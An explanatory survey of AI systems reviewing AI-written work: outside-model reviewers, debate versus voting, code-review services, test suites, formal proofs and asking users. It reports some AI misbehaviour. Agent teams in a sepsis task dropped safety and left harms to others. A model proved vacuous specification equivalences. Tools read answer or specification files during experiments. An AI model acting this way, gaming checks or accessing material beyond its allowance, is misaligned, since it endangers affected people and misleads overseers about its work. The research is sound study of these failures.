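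The models showed little sign of specialising in different types of error. GPT-5.4, again with the request, found more errors of all five types than Claude did. It found 58% of factual errors compared with Claude's 48%, and 53% of internal contradictions compared with 37%. Its lead was smallest on missing content, at 21% compared with 19%. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

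Weaker outside models offered no clear advantage. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an F1 of 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, both below the 28.6% of a fresh Claude session. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, added to the pair of Claude and GPT-5.4, found only two errors that they had missed, which raised the share of errors found to 58.0%.

An outside model can also raise its own false alarms. By Song's rough keyword count, 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps or habits in the reviewer's training. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the work didn't exist. A reviewer with older training data may well object to something the generator describes correctly.

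For the main comparison, Song has the raw output of the outside reviewers but only another Claude session's transcription of the Claude reviews. Three runs of the Claude review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figure uses the run that found 56. Across the other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

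A program also matched all the reports to the planted errors, and nobody audited the matches. A report that named the right line could earn credit even if it described the wrong problem. As in Song's study of fresh-session review, the mix of Korean and English may also have led the program to undercount the errors Claude found. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, though none of its reports mentioned them.

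Song then repeated the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public collection of model answers in which people marked the errors, using Claude 3 Opus as the outside reviewer. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with the outside one raised the share of faulty answers detected by 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

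## Do debates and teams of reviewers beat a single reviewer?

A team of models usually beats one model that answers once, but most of the gain comes from voting on several answers, and little comes from discussion. Given the same budget, a single model that answers several times and takes a majority vote does about as well as a debate. Teams look more useful when each model searches the same work for errors without having to agree on an answer with the others, though the best-known figures for that design come from the company that sells it.

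### How the designs work

In a debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning, and keeps or changes its own answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority's answer becomes the team's. A plain majority vote counts the first answers without any discussion. In a mixture of agents, another model reads all the separate answers and writes a combined one.

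Teams that review a draft often divide the work instead. Specialised reviewers read the same draft in parallel, with one looking for security flaws and another for arithmetic errors, for example, and the system pools their reports. This also pools each reviewer's false alarms, so some systems add a verification stage, in which another model tries to refute each reported error separately. Suppose the reviewers report 10 real errors and 20 false alarms, and the verifier keeps 90% of the real errors and 10% of the false alarms. The user then gets 9 real errors and 2 false alarms, which raises the share of correct reports from 33% to 82%. But the verifier has discarded one real error, and it can't recover any that the reviewers missed.

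Debate costs more than the number of answers suggests, because from the second round on each model also reads what the others wrote. Let K be the number of models, T the number of rounds, and r the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes itself (the rest being the question and instructions). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the cost as

cost in independent answers = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

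With five models, three rounds and r = 0.2, the total is 15 + 8 = 23, so a fair test compares this debate with a vote among 23 separate answers.

### Debate against a plain vote

Du and colleagues introduced this form of debate in 2023. According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), Du's team reported significant gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Because the comparison was with a single model working alone, the gains could have come from the discussion or simply from the extra answers.

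Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated these two explanations. They had five copies of a model answer questions from seven tests, took a vote on the first answers, and then let the copies debate. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote among five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
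| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Two other debate layouts, one in which each copy received only some of the answers and one in which a central copy combined them, also scored below the vote on average. But Qwen's result depends on one test, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99%, a single answer 81% and the two-round debate 76%. Without that test, the vote and the two-round debate both score about 73% with Qwen, while the vote stays about 2.5 points ahead with Llama.

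#### The argument that debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model of debate, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When the agent reads the others' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight each time somebody gives it. Write S for the agent's total weight, p for its chance of being right, n for the number of answers it reads, and q for the average chance that those answers are right. After one round,

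expected chance of being right = (Sp + nq) / (S + n)

If all the agents start out alike, q equals p, and the formula reduces to p. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale.

For example, suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears. On average, it sees three right answers and two wrong ones, so its weights become 9 and 6, and its chance of being right is still 60%. That chance rises to 73% if all five answers are right and falls to 40% if all five are wrong, but the average over many runs stays at 60%.

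Voting does better because it uses the five answers while they are still independent. At least three of the five are right in about 68% of cases. If the agents debate for one round before voting, the figure falls slightly, to 67.5%, because they have all read the same five answers and tend to be wrong together. But voting only works well when the right answer is the most likely one. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and there is one tempting wrong answer, a vote of five is right in 32% of cases.

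The model's central assumption is that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a right answer with a good proof has no more influence than a wrong one with a bad proof. Supporters of debate would deny this. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that real language models do respond to arguments, and that a peer's reasoning influenced them more than its bare answer. But the influence often came before an agent had done any reasoning of its own, since an agent stopped right after reading its peers' responses frequently gave the same changed answer. For debate to raise accuracy, right reasoning must also persuade more often than wrong reasoning.

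Debate seems to improve the average agent's accuracy a little. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. In Ferreira and colleagues' larger set of debates, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. This gain matters only if debate improves accuracy more than a vote does.

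### Tests at equal cost

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 23 open-weight models, allowing each method nine written answers per question. Either three copies of a model debated for three rounds, or one model wrote nine separate answers and a vote among them decided the result. On academic multiple-choice questions, a single answer was right 69.9% of the time, debate 76.5% and voting 76.8%. On common-sense questions, the figures were 72.6%, 78.3% and 80.6%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, because the copies also had to process each other's answers.

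Their first results understated how well debate performed. Transcripts grow with every round, and some of the long-reasoning models hit their length limit and returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. Across one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 after the team reran the affected debates with a higher limit. Other studies that find debate harmful may have the same flaw.

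In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) instead gave single models and teams the same number of tokens to spend on reasoning. The questions required combining several facts. With 500 reasoning tokens in total, a single model averaged 39.0% and a debate between two models 38.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as its debates scored 66.0% and 43.5% on the two tests, compared with 60.0% and 39.1% for the single model. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to Gemini tends to show far less reasoning than its budget allows, so a team, which makes several calls, may have done more reasoning. They also expect teams to become competitive when a single model handles a long or cluttered prompt badly.

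Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote or similar baseline. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared against that baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often teams win in the literature as a whole.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a debate among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 250 hard multiple-choice questions. The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. That difference in accuracy could be chance. But the debate ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, while five separate answers all agreed on a wrong one for only 2.4%. A user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often by the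 debate.

#### When members know different things

Discussion should help most when each agent has evidence the others lack, because voting can't pool it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five agents had to pick one of four candidates. All of them saw facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right one. Agents that debated were right in 18.2% of cases, while a vote among 30 separate answers was right in 1.0% at almost the same cost.

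That is weak evidence for debate, because guessing would have scored 25%. A sham debate, in which agents read messages about unrelated puzzles, scored 24.8%. The agents shared all of their private facts in only 6% of puzzles. A single model that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. This was a small, old model, and a stronger one may share evidence better. But when one reviewer can read all the documents, splitting them among several creates a problem that the reviewers then have to solve through discussion.

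### Do mixed teams do better?

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, different models might correct each other. But the weaker models in a mixed team also contribute worse answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with six open models. A seventh call combined their answers, and a GPT-4 judge compared the result with a reference answer. The mixed team won 59.1% of these comparisons. Combining six answers from the best model instead raised the figure to 65.7%. That model won 53.1% by itself, and the other five won between 25.4% and 43.9%.

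In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used three specialist models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. Even on a blend of all three subjects, only 2 of 13 mixtures beat repeated answers from the best specialist for each subject, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. A mixture may still be safer for someone who doesn't know which model is best at each subject.

Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine answers from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a small but clear difference. In debate, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model, but voting already provided the benefit of mixing models. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by more than 10 points,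 and this happened more often with voting than with debate.

A mixture of models can therefore help when its members are similar in ability. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), a vote among three different models of about 30 billion parameters scored slightly higher than a vote among five copies of one of them. Shared mistakes limit such gains, as they did for the panel of nine judges that was worth about two independent votes.

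Giving copies of one model different personas is a poor substitute for using different models. When Ferreira and colleagues assigned personas such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, accuracy fell on most tasks. Three nearly identical personas did the most harm, lowering accuracy on common-sense questions by 7.3 points, so the loss came from the personas themselves rather than their variety. Choi and colleagues got mixed results with professional roles. A team that included a doctor and a psychologist did slightly better on medical questions by debating (84.2%) than by voting (82.4%), but a team with a different set of roles did worse on school mathematics by debating (80.3%) than by voting (93.7%).

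### How groups reach wrong answers

Discussion can spread errors as well as correct them. Qu and colleagues showed models made-up answers from six peers, and found that unanimous wrong answers did more harm than unanimous right answers did good. The unanimous wrong answers also made the models' mistakes more alike, since 56.8% of the answers that were already wrong switched to the peers' wrong answer. These switches don't change the number of right answers, but they remove disagreement that might have alerted a user.

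When the peers disagreed with each other, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" also raised the share of right answers that models abandoned, from 15.6% to 20.6%. Telling models to reason step by step made them better at resisting unanimous wrong peers, but less willing to accept a correction.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) gives a more favourable account of peer influence. It examined 1,811 cases in which a model was wrong and kept its answer when it reflected alone. No peer had the right answer in 49.2% of these cases, and a majority of peers had it in only 11.3%. Once the comparison accounted for these differences in peers' answers, helpful influence was stronger than harmful influence.

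In a controlled test from the same paper, GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time when none of its four peers was right, 14.0% with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The two studies disagree about which direction of influence is stronger, but in both, the number of models that hold an answer strongly affects the outcome. On hard questions, often only one model has the right answer, and it will usually fail to persuade the others.

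### Criticism that nobody uses

A specialised reviewer can find an error and still fail to get it fixed. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of solving 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One was a pipeline in which a planner broke the problem down, a solver wrote an answer, and a reviewer approved it or sent it back. Another was an open group in which three equal members discussed a shared answer and could submit it only if all three approved. Every system except the model that answered once could try again when a grader rejected its answer, so the table also gives the score for first submissions.

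| System | First submission right | Right in the end | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,000 |
| One model with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 |
| Pipeline with a reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 |
| Open group | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 |

Both teams clearly improved the first submission, and they could not have used the grader to do it. This is among the better results for discussion. But the open group used about as many tokens as 33 single answers, and none of the four systems took a vote among separate answers.

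The pipeline's reviewer was the more reliable critic, with 86% of its warnings pointing to a real error, compared with 64% in the open group. But the pipeline changed its next answer after only 33.6% of correct warnings, while the open group did so after 93.5%. Part of this difference comes from the rules, which let members of the open group edit the shared answer themselves. That openness also made the group more likely to abandon a right answer when the criticism was wrong. It kept the right answer only 71% of the time in those cases, compared with 92% for the pipeline.

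To get the solver to use more of the criticism, Yang and colleagues required it to acknowledge each point. The solver acknowledged the criticism but kept its answer. The share of correct warnings that led to a change fell to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. Placing the criticism directly in the text that the solver was working from raised final accuracy to 86.3%. The reason is unclear, since correct warnings still led to a change less often (22.7%) than in the original pipeline. In a smaller test with a Google model, the open group again used far more of the correct criticism, but the ranking of the systems by accuracy changed. A reviewer can therefore help only if the solver uses its criticism, but how much criticism the solver uses doesn't determine which design is best.

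### Errors that belong to nobody

Dividing a job among reviewers can leave nobody checking the whole. People are less likely to act on a problem when others could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in teams of Claude models. A manager divided a programming task among eight coders, and the researchers compared the team's work with a single agent's.

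One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals on these patients, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up rather than whether their answer was correct.

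Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone or in one team poorly predicted its behaviour in another team.

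Records of the sepsis runs suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to see that it missed sick patients. When they did see it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's detection rate for sepsis cases was 24 percentage points higher than the team's. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to 4 points. This doesn't prove the cause, because a more cautious team might both test more and choose a safer program. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

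Review within the team did not reliably help. The researchers tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety also failed. The best results came from making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everybody before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, the specification alone by 15, and both together by 32.

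Naming a lead seems to have led to more testing and fixing, while the document seems mainly to have made the coders' individual choices more cautious. Either measure alone gave uneven results across models, and even with both, Opus 4.6 scored about 8 points below the single agent on the news task. The lesson for a team of reviewers is to give one member the whole product to check and the authority to act on what it finds.

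### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's Code Review service uses a team of agents to search for bugs, so the agents don't have to agree on one answer. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the service starts the team whenever a programmer opens a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. The agents look for bugs in parallel, verify them to filter out false alarms, and rank them by severity. The programmer gets one summary, plus comments on the relevant lines. Larger changes get more agents, and a person still decides whether to accept the change.

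Anthropic uses the service on nearly all of its own pull requests. Since it was introduced, the share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The service reports issues on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with 7.5 issues on average, and on 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the service flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone.

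These are the most encouraging figures for a team of AI reviewers in everyday work, but they measure accepted findings, not missed bugs. A service that found one obvious bug in every large change and missed ten others could have the same acceptance rate. The figure of under 1% may also understate false alarms, because a busy engineer can ignore a doubtful comment without marking it as wrong.

The rise from 16% to 54% is relative to Anthropic's reviews before it introduced the service, when code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and many changes got only a quick look. Anthropic gives no results for a single AI reviewer on the same changes, so it is unclear how much the parallel agents or the verification stage contributed.

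A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. If a review costs $20 and the service caused the whole rise, each additional pull request with a substantive comment costs about $53 (20 divided by 0.38). Anthropic also offers a cheaper, less thorough review tool. Running both on code changes that were later found to have bugs would show how many more of those bugs the expensive one catches.

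## What changes when the reviewer has tests, sources or the user's answers?

Outside evidence lets a reviewer fix errors that rereading alone cannot, but each kind of evidence helps with only some errors. A test run shows what a program does, a rulebook shows what the rule is, and the user's answer shows what the user wanted. Evidence can also contain the same mistake as the draft, especially when a model bases the tests or formal requirements on its own misreading of the request.

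In the notation of the information limit, evidence E raises the most that a final answer can reveal about the right answer T from I(T; X) to

I(T; X, E) = I(T; X) + I(T; E | X)

The last term measures how much the evidence reveals about the right answer to someone who already has the prompt, the files and the model's weights. When the user says which language the Swiss office needs, that term equals the full 0.97 bits that were missing. A test run can be useful even when the term is zero. A program's output follows from its code and input, so a perfect reasoner could predict it without running the program. But language models make mistakes when they trace code by reading it, and running the code avoids those mistakes.

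### Is review without a specification circular?

Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is circular unless the reviewer has a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Without one, the reviewer can compare the program only with itself. If a similar model wrote the program, the reviewer will tend to miss the same errors the writer missed. A model from another company may miss different errors, but it has no more information about what the user wanted. Zietsman proposes an executable specification, a set of examples of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests.

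Zietsman tested the argument in three small experiments. Each used five short programs with one planted bug per program, and each model reviewed every program five times without a specification. The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found every bug in every review. This refutes the strong form of the argument, because Claude had no specification but knew how leap years work.

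The second experiment used bugs that violate the conventions of a particular trade, and Claude found them in 19 of 25 reviews. It missed one bug in all five attempts. The program interpolated interest rates linearly, although the market convention is log-linear. Claude instead raised a concern about sorting and declared the program correct.

The third experiment used more obscure conventions and four reviewers, two of which were built on Anthropic models. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each bug.

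| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Code for an external cause accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong check-digit rule for ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. On the fuel rule, Claude wrongly identified the swapped values as correct in all five reviews. Using another model family helped there because Gemini got the rule right, but no model got the rule about diagnoses right.

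The executable specifications caught every bug in all three experiments, but that was almost guaranteed because their author knew where the bugs were. A mistake in the second experiment, where comments in the first version of the programs stated the convention, is more instructive. Claude could find the bug by comparing the code with the comment, so one sentence of ordinary prose served as a specification. Zietsman had to remove the comments and start again.

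The argument that review is circular therefore holds only for requirements that the reviewer doesn't know, wasn't told and can't look up. An unpublished company policy is the clearest example, and no public experiment can test that case.

### Looking up the source

The diagnosis rule that all four models missed is in published coding guidelines, so a reviewer with those guidelines could have checked the program against them. Zietsman did not plan to test this, but something similar happened in the first Gemini run, when Gemini's tool found the experiment's specification files on the computer and read them before answering. Zietsman then had to repeat the run without access to files.

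Retrieval lets a reviewer check claims against a source instead of relying on the model's own knowledge. This can expose a wrong dose, an outdated tax rate or the invented author names that Song's reviewer missed. But a source can be wrong or out of date, and it may not cover the case in question. A drug reference lists the standard dose, for example, but not what a particular patient takes now. The reviewer also has to suspect a claim before looking it up, and Claude had no reason to look up the swapped fuel reserves because it was sure of them. A rule to check every figure against a source would therefore help more than a rule to check doubtful ones.

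A reviewer can miss errors even when it has the source. The models that judged medical notes had the full transcript of each consultation but missed most of the omissions in the notes.

### Running the program

Running a program exposes crashes, endless loops and missing components. A test can expose a wrong result only if it includes the expected result. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, the expected results will be based on its own interpretation of the request, as happened with Shashank's contradictory requests.

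Tests can also be correct but too weak to find many faults. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source applications and had them write a full set of tests for each, without seeing the application. They ran each set on the real application to check that the tests were valid, then on an average of 74 faulty versions, each breaking one requirement, to see how many faults the tests caught. The last column shows how well the same agents did when they had to build the application instead.

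| Agent's model | Valid tests | Faulty versions caught | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |

The agents had understood the specifications well enough to build most of what they described, so misreading can't explain the weak tests. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the working application along with the specification raised the share of valid tests to 98.4%, but the share of faults caught rose only to 38.1%. Usually, the tests missed a fault because they left out the case that would have exposed it. For example, one specification required a search command to accept several files, and a faulty version ignored all but the first. Opus caught the fault by testing with two files, while Sol tested with one. In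 another case, the application produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus's test for that feature checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands.

A passed test suite is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 60% of programs are correct and the rest each contain one fault of this kind. All the correct programs and 44.5% of the faulty ones would pass Opus's valid tests, so about 77% of the programs that passed would be correct (0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.445)). Real faults may be easier to catch, because the researchers deliberately built faulty versions that few tests would detect, and 73% of those versions failed exactly one test in the reference suite.

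Combining test suites from different models helped only a little. Opus's tests caught 54% of all the faulty versions, and adding Sol's and Gemini's tests raised this to 59%. If the three models had missed faults independently, their combined tests would have caught about 82%.

All of these scores depend on an unusually thorough specification, typically more than 5,000 words long. On 30 applications, Egashira and colleagues replaced it with the developers' documentation, which gave Sol fewer written requirements to test. Sol wrote 40% fewer tests, a smaller share of them were valid, and the share of faults caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

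### Reading the whole repository

A reviewer that sees only the changed lines of a program can't tell whether they fit the rest. If a change renames a function, for instance, the error may be in another file that still uses the old name.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the code reviewer in Codex. The team compared GPT-5 when it could see only the code change with GPT-5 when it could also read the whole repository (all of a project's files) and run code. With only the change, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training for code review improved it further. The comparison added both kinds of access together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

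OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If fixing the bug saves an hour, the comment is worth making when it is at least 37.5% likely to be correct. If fixing it saves only 15 minutes, the comment must be at least about 86% likely to be correct. A reviewer should therefore report a serious problem on much weaker evidence than a minor one.

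When Codex's cloud version writes a pull request entirely by itself, the reviewer comments on it 36% of the time. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Inside OpenAI, where the system reviews every pull request, authors change the code in response to 52.7% of comments. By October 2025 the system was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Like Anthropic's figures for its own service, these response rates measure how useful the comments seemed to programmers, not how many bugs the reviewer missed.

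The same underlying model was trained both to generate code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs that this weakens the review. They took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much reasoning the new reviewer could do. It found many of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, but it consistently did better on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's own code. Still, the better results on human-written code in both comparisons are what one would expect if the reviewer misses some kinds of mistakes that it also makes when generating code. The two kinds of code may also contain different bugs, and these measurements can't separate the explanations.

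Even the whole repository doesn't show what the programmer intended. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that the AI reviewer also often lacks the full environment in which the program will run, so it still has to guess. People find its comments hard to judge. Trębacz once spent an hour on a comment that seemed wrong before finding it was right. She said some programmers had begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe.

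### Proving the program correct

A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. The programmer or model writes the requirements as a formal specification, in a mathematical language, and then writes a proof that the program meets them. Software such as the proof assistant Lean checks every step. A completed proof rules out any violation of the specification, so the remaining risk, as with the gift-card program, is that the specification does not match what the user meant.

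This risk is large in practice. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems for Lean, each with an English description and a formal specification written by a person. Coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 worked through the problems and reported anything that seemed wrong. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

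The agents still proved programs correct against many of the faulty specifications (34 for Claude, 33 for GPT-5.4 and 24 for Kimi). Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the faults. A proof attempt fails when a specification requires something impossible or rules out a correct program, but it succeeds easily when a specification requires too little. The agents found most of the faults by writing their own specification from the English description and comparing it with the one they were given.

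In 48 of the 80 cases, the author wrote the requirement incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was to write "the input is valid and the result is right" instead of "if the input is valid, then the result is right". No program can meet the first version on an invalid input. Another 21 specifications misinterpreted the English description.

Comparing two specifications can fail in a stranger way. CLEVER accepts an agent's specification Q as equivalent to the reference P if the agent proves that, for every program f,

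f meets P on all inputs if and only if f meets Q on all inputs

Suppose specification P requires a number that is both even and odd, and specification Q requires a number larger than itself. No program can meet either one, so the statement "a program meets P exactly when it meets Q" is true for every program. Claude proved two such empty equivalences on faulty problems. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications one input at a time, or first showing that each specification has a program that meets it.

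On 13 further problems, the reference was sound, but no agent's specification ever matched it. The English allowed another reasonable reading, and a proof can't show which one was intended.

#### Writing the specification in two languages

Having a model write a specification several times and checking whether the versions agree can miss errors, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. One task in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications that a Qwen model wrote, 5 were correct and 8 shared an error that allowed the answer −1 for any list. A vote would choose the faulty version, and a program that wrongly returned −1 would then pass.

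Dai and colleagues tried to reduce such shared errors by having the model write each specification separately in two small formal languages. For each task, their system creates the languages by cutting ten of the model's draft specifications into fragments in two different ways, which gives each language different building blocks. The system accepts the specification only if a logic solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

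When two specifications were both wrong, they shared the same error in 25.2% of pairs written in one ordinary language and 21.9% of pairs written in the two special languages. On a harder set of problems, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. Depending on the model and the problem set, 50% to 81% of the specifications the method accepted were correct, compared with 28% to 70% of those chosen by voting. But the method produced a specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, while voting produced one for 73% and 49%.

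The improvement is modest because the same model still reads the same request. The versions in the two languages also come from the same ten drafts. In most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of those drafts was adequate.

A disagreement between the languages can be more useful than an agreement because it can show what to ask the user. One task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but the task didn't say what should happen when the second word is empty. For that case, the answer was yes under all ten specifications in one language and no under eight of ten in the other. The system can't decide which answer is right, so the user has to.

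### Asking the user

Only the user's answer can settle what the user meant. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much lost performance agents recover by asking the user for missing information. They removed one or two facts from the instructions for each of 100 tasks that required software tools, then ran agents with and without a way to ask questions. A language model that knew the missing facts played the user. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three runs.

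| Model | Full instructions | Facts removed | Facts removed, questions allowed | Share of loss restored | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 58% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 55% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 48% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 43% | 50% |

Asking the user questions recovered roughly half of the loss, although the user knew all the missing facts. The loss was this large partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that three of the models had already solved, which is why those three score 100. Half of the shortened versions they used were ones that agents had always failed.

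The effect of a missing fact depended on its kind. When a constraint was missing, such as a threshold or a date range, Opus solved 36.7% of tasks, and asking questions raised this to 77.5%. When an input was missing, such as which file to use, asking raised its score from 40.8% to 83.7%. Missing background knowledge did little harm, and Opus still solved 91.7% of those tasks. The large recovery for constraints seems to conflict with AM-BENCH, where agents seldom asked about missing constraints, but a missing threshold can stop an agent's work, while an agent can continue without knowing about a prohibition.

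Models differ in how readily they ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every run, and a judge model found unnecessary ones in 38% of those runs. Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of the runs where it asked any. On a set of software repairs, Sonnet asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and rose from 69% to 91%. The prompt also affects how much a model asks. When the prompt told Sonnet that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 43% more questions than usual, but its average progress on the tool tasks improved by only another 2.3 points. When the prompt said that the user was very busy, Sonnet asked a third fewer questions and its progress fell by 6.6 points.

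#### Which questions are worth asking?

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different combinations of facts from real bug reports and estimated how much each kind of fact contributed to an agent's success in repairing the software. Error information, such as the exact error message, contributed most (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the repair (0.098) and then the software version and environment. The expected behaviour scored 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative, but it is plausible that error messages help most because they often point to the faulty part of the program.

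They then trained a small model to ask about the more valuable facts and avoid questions a user could not answer. The repair agent succeeded on 22.4% of 250 incomplete reports without questions, and on 41.6% when given the full versions. GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per report and raised the success rate to 35.6%, recovering about 69% of the loss. The trained model asked an average of 3.0 and raised the rate to 36.8%, recovering about 75%. The two models differ by only three repairs, so the gain from training is fewer questions.

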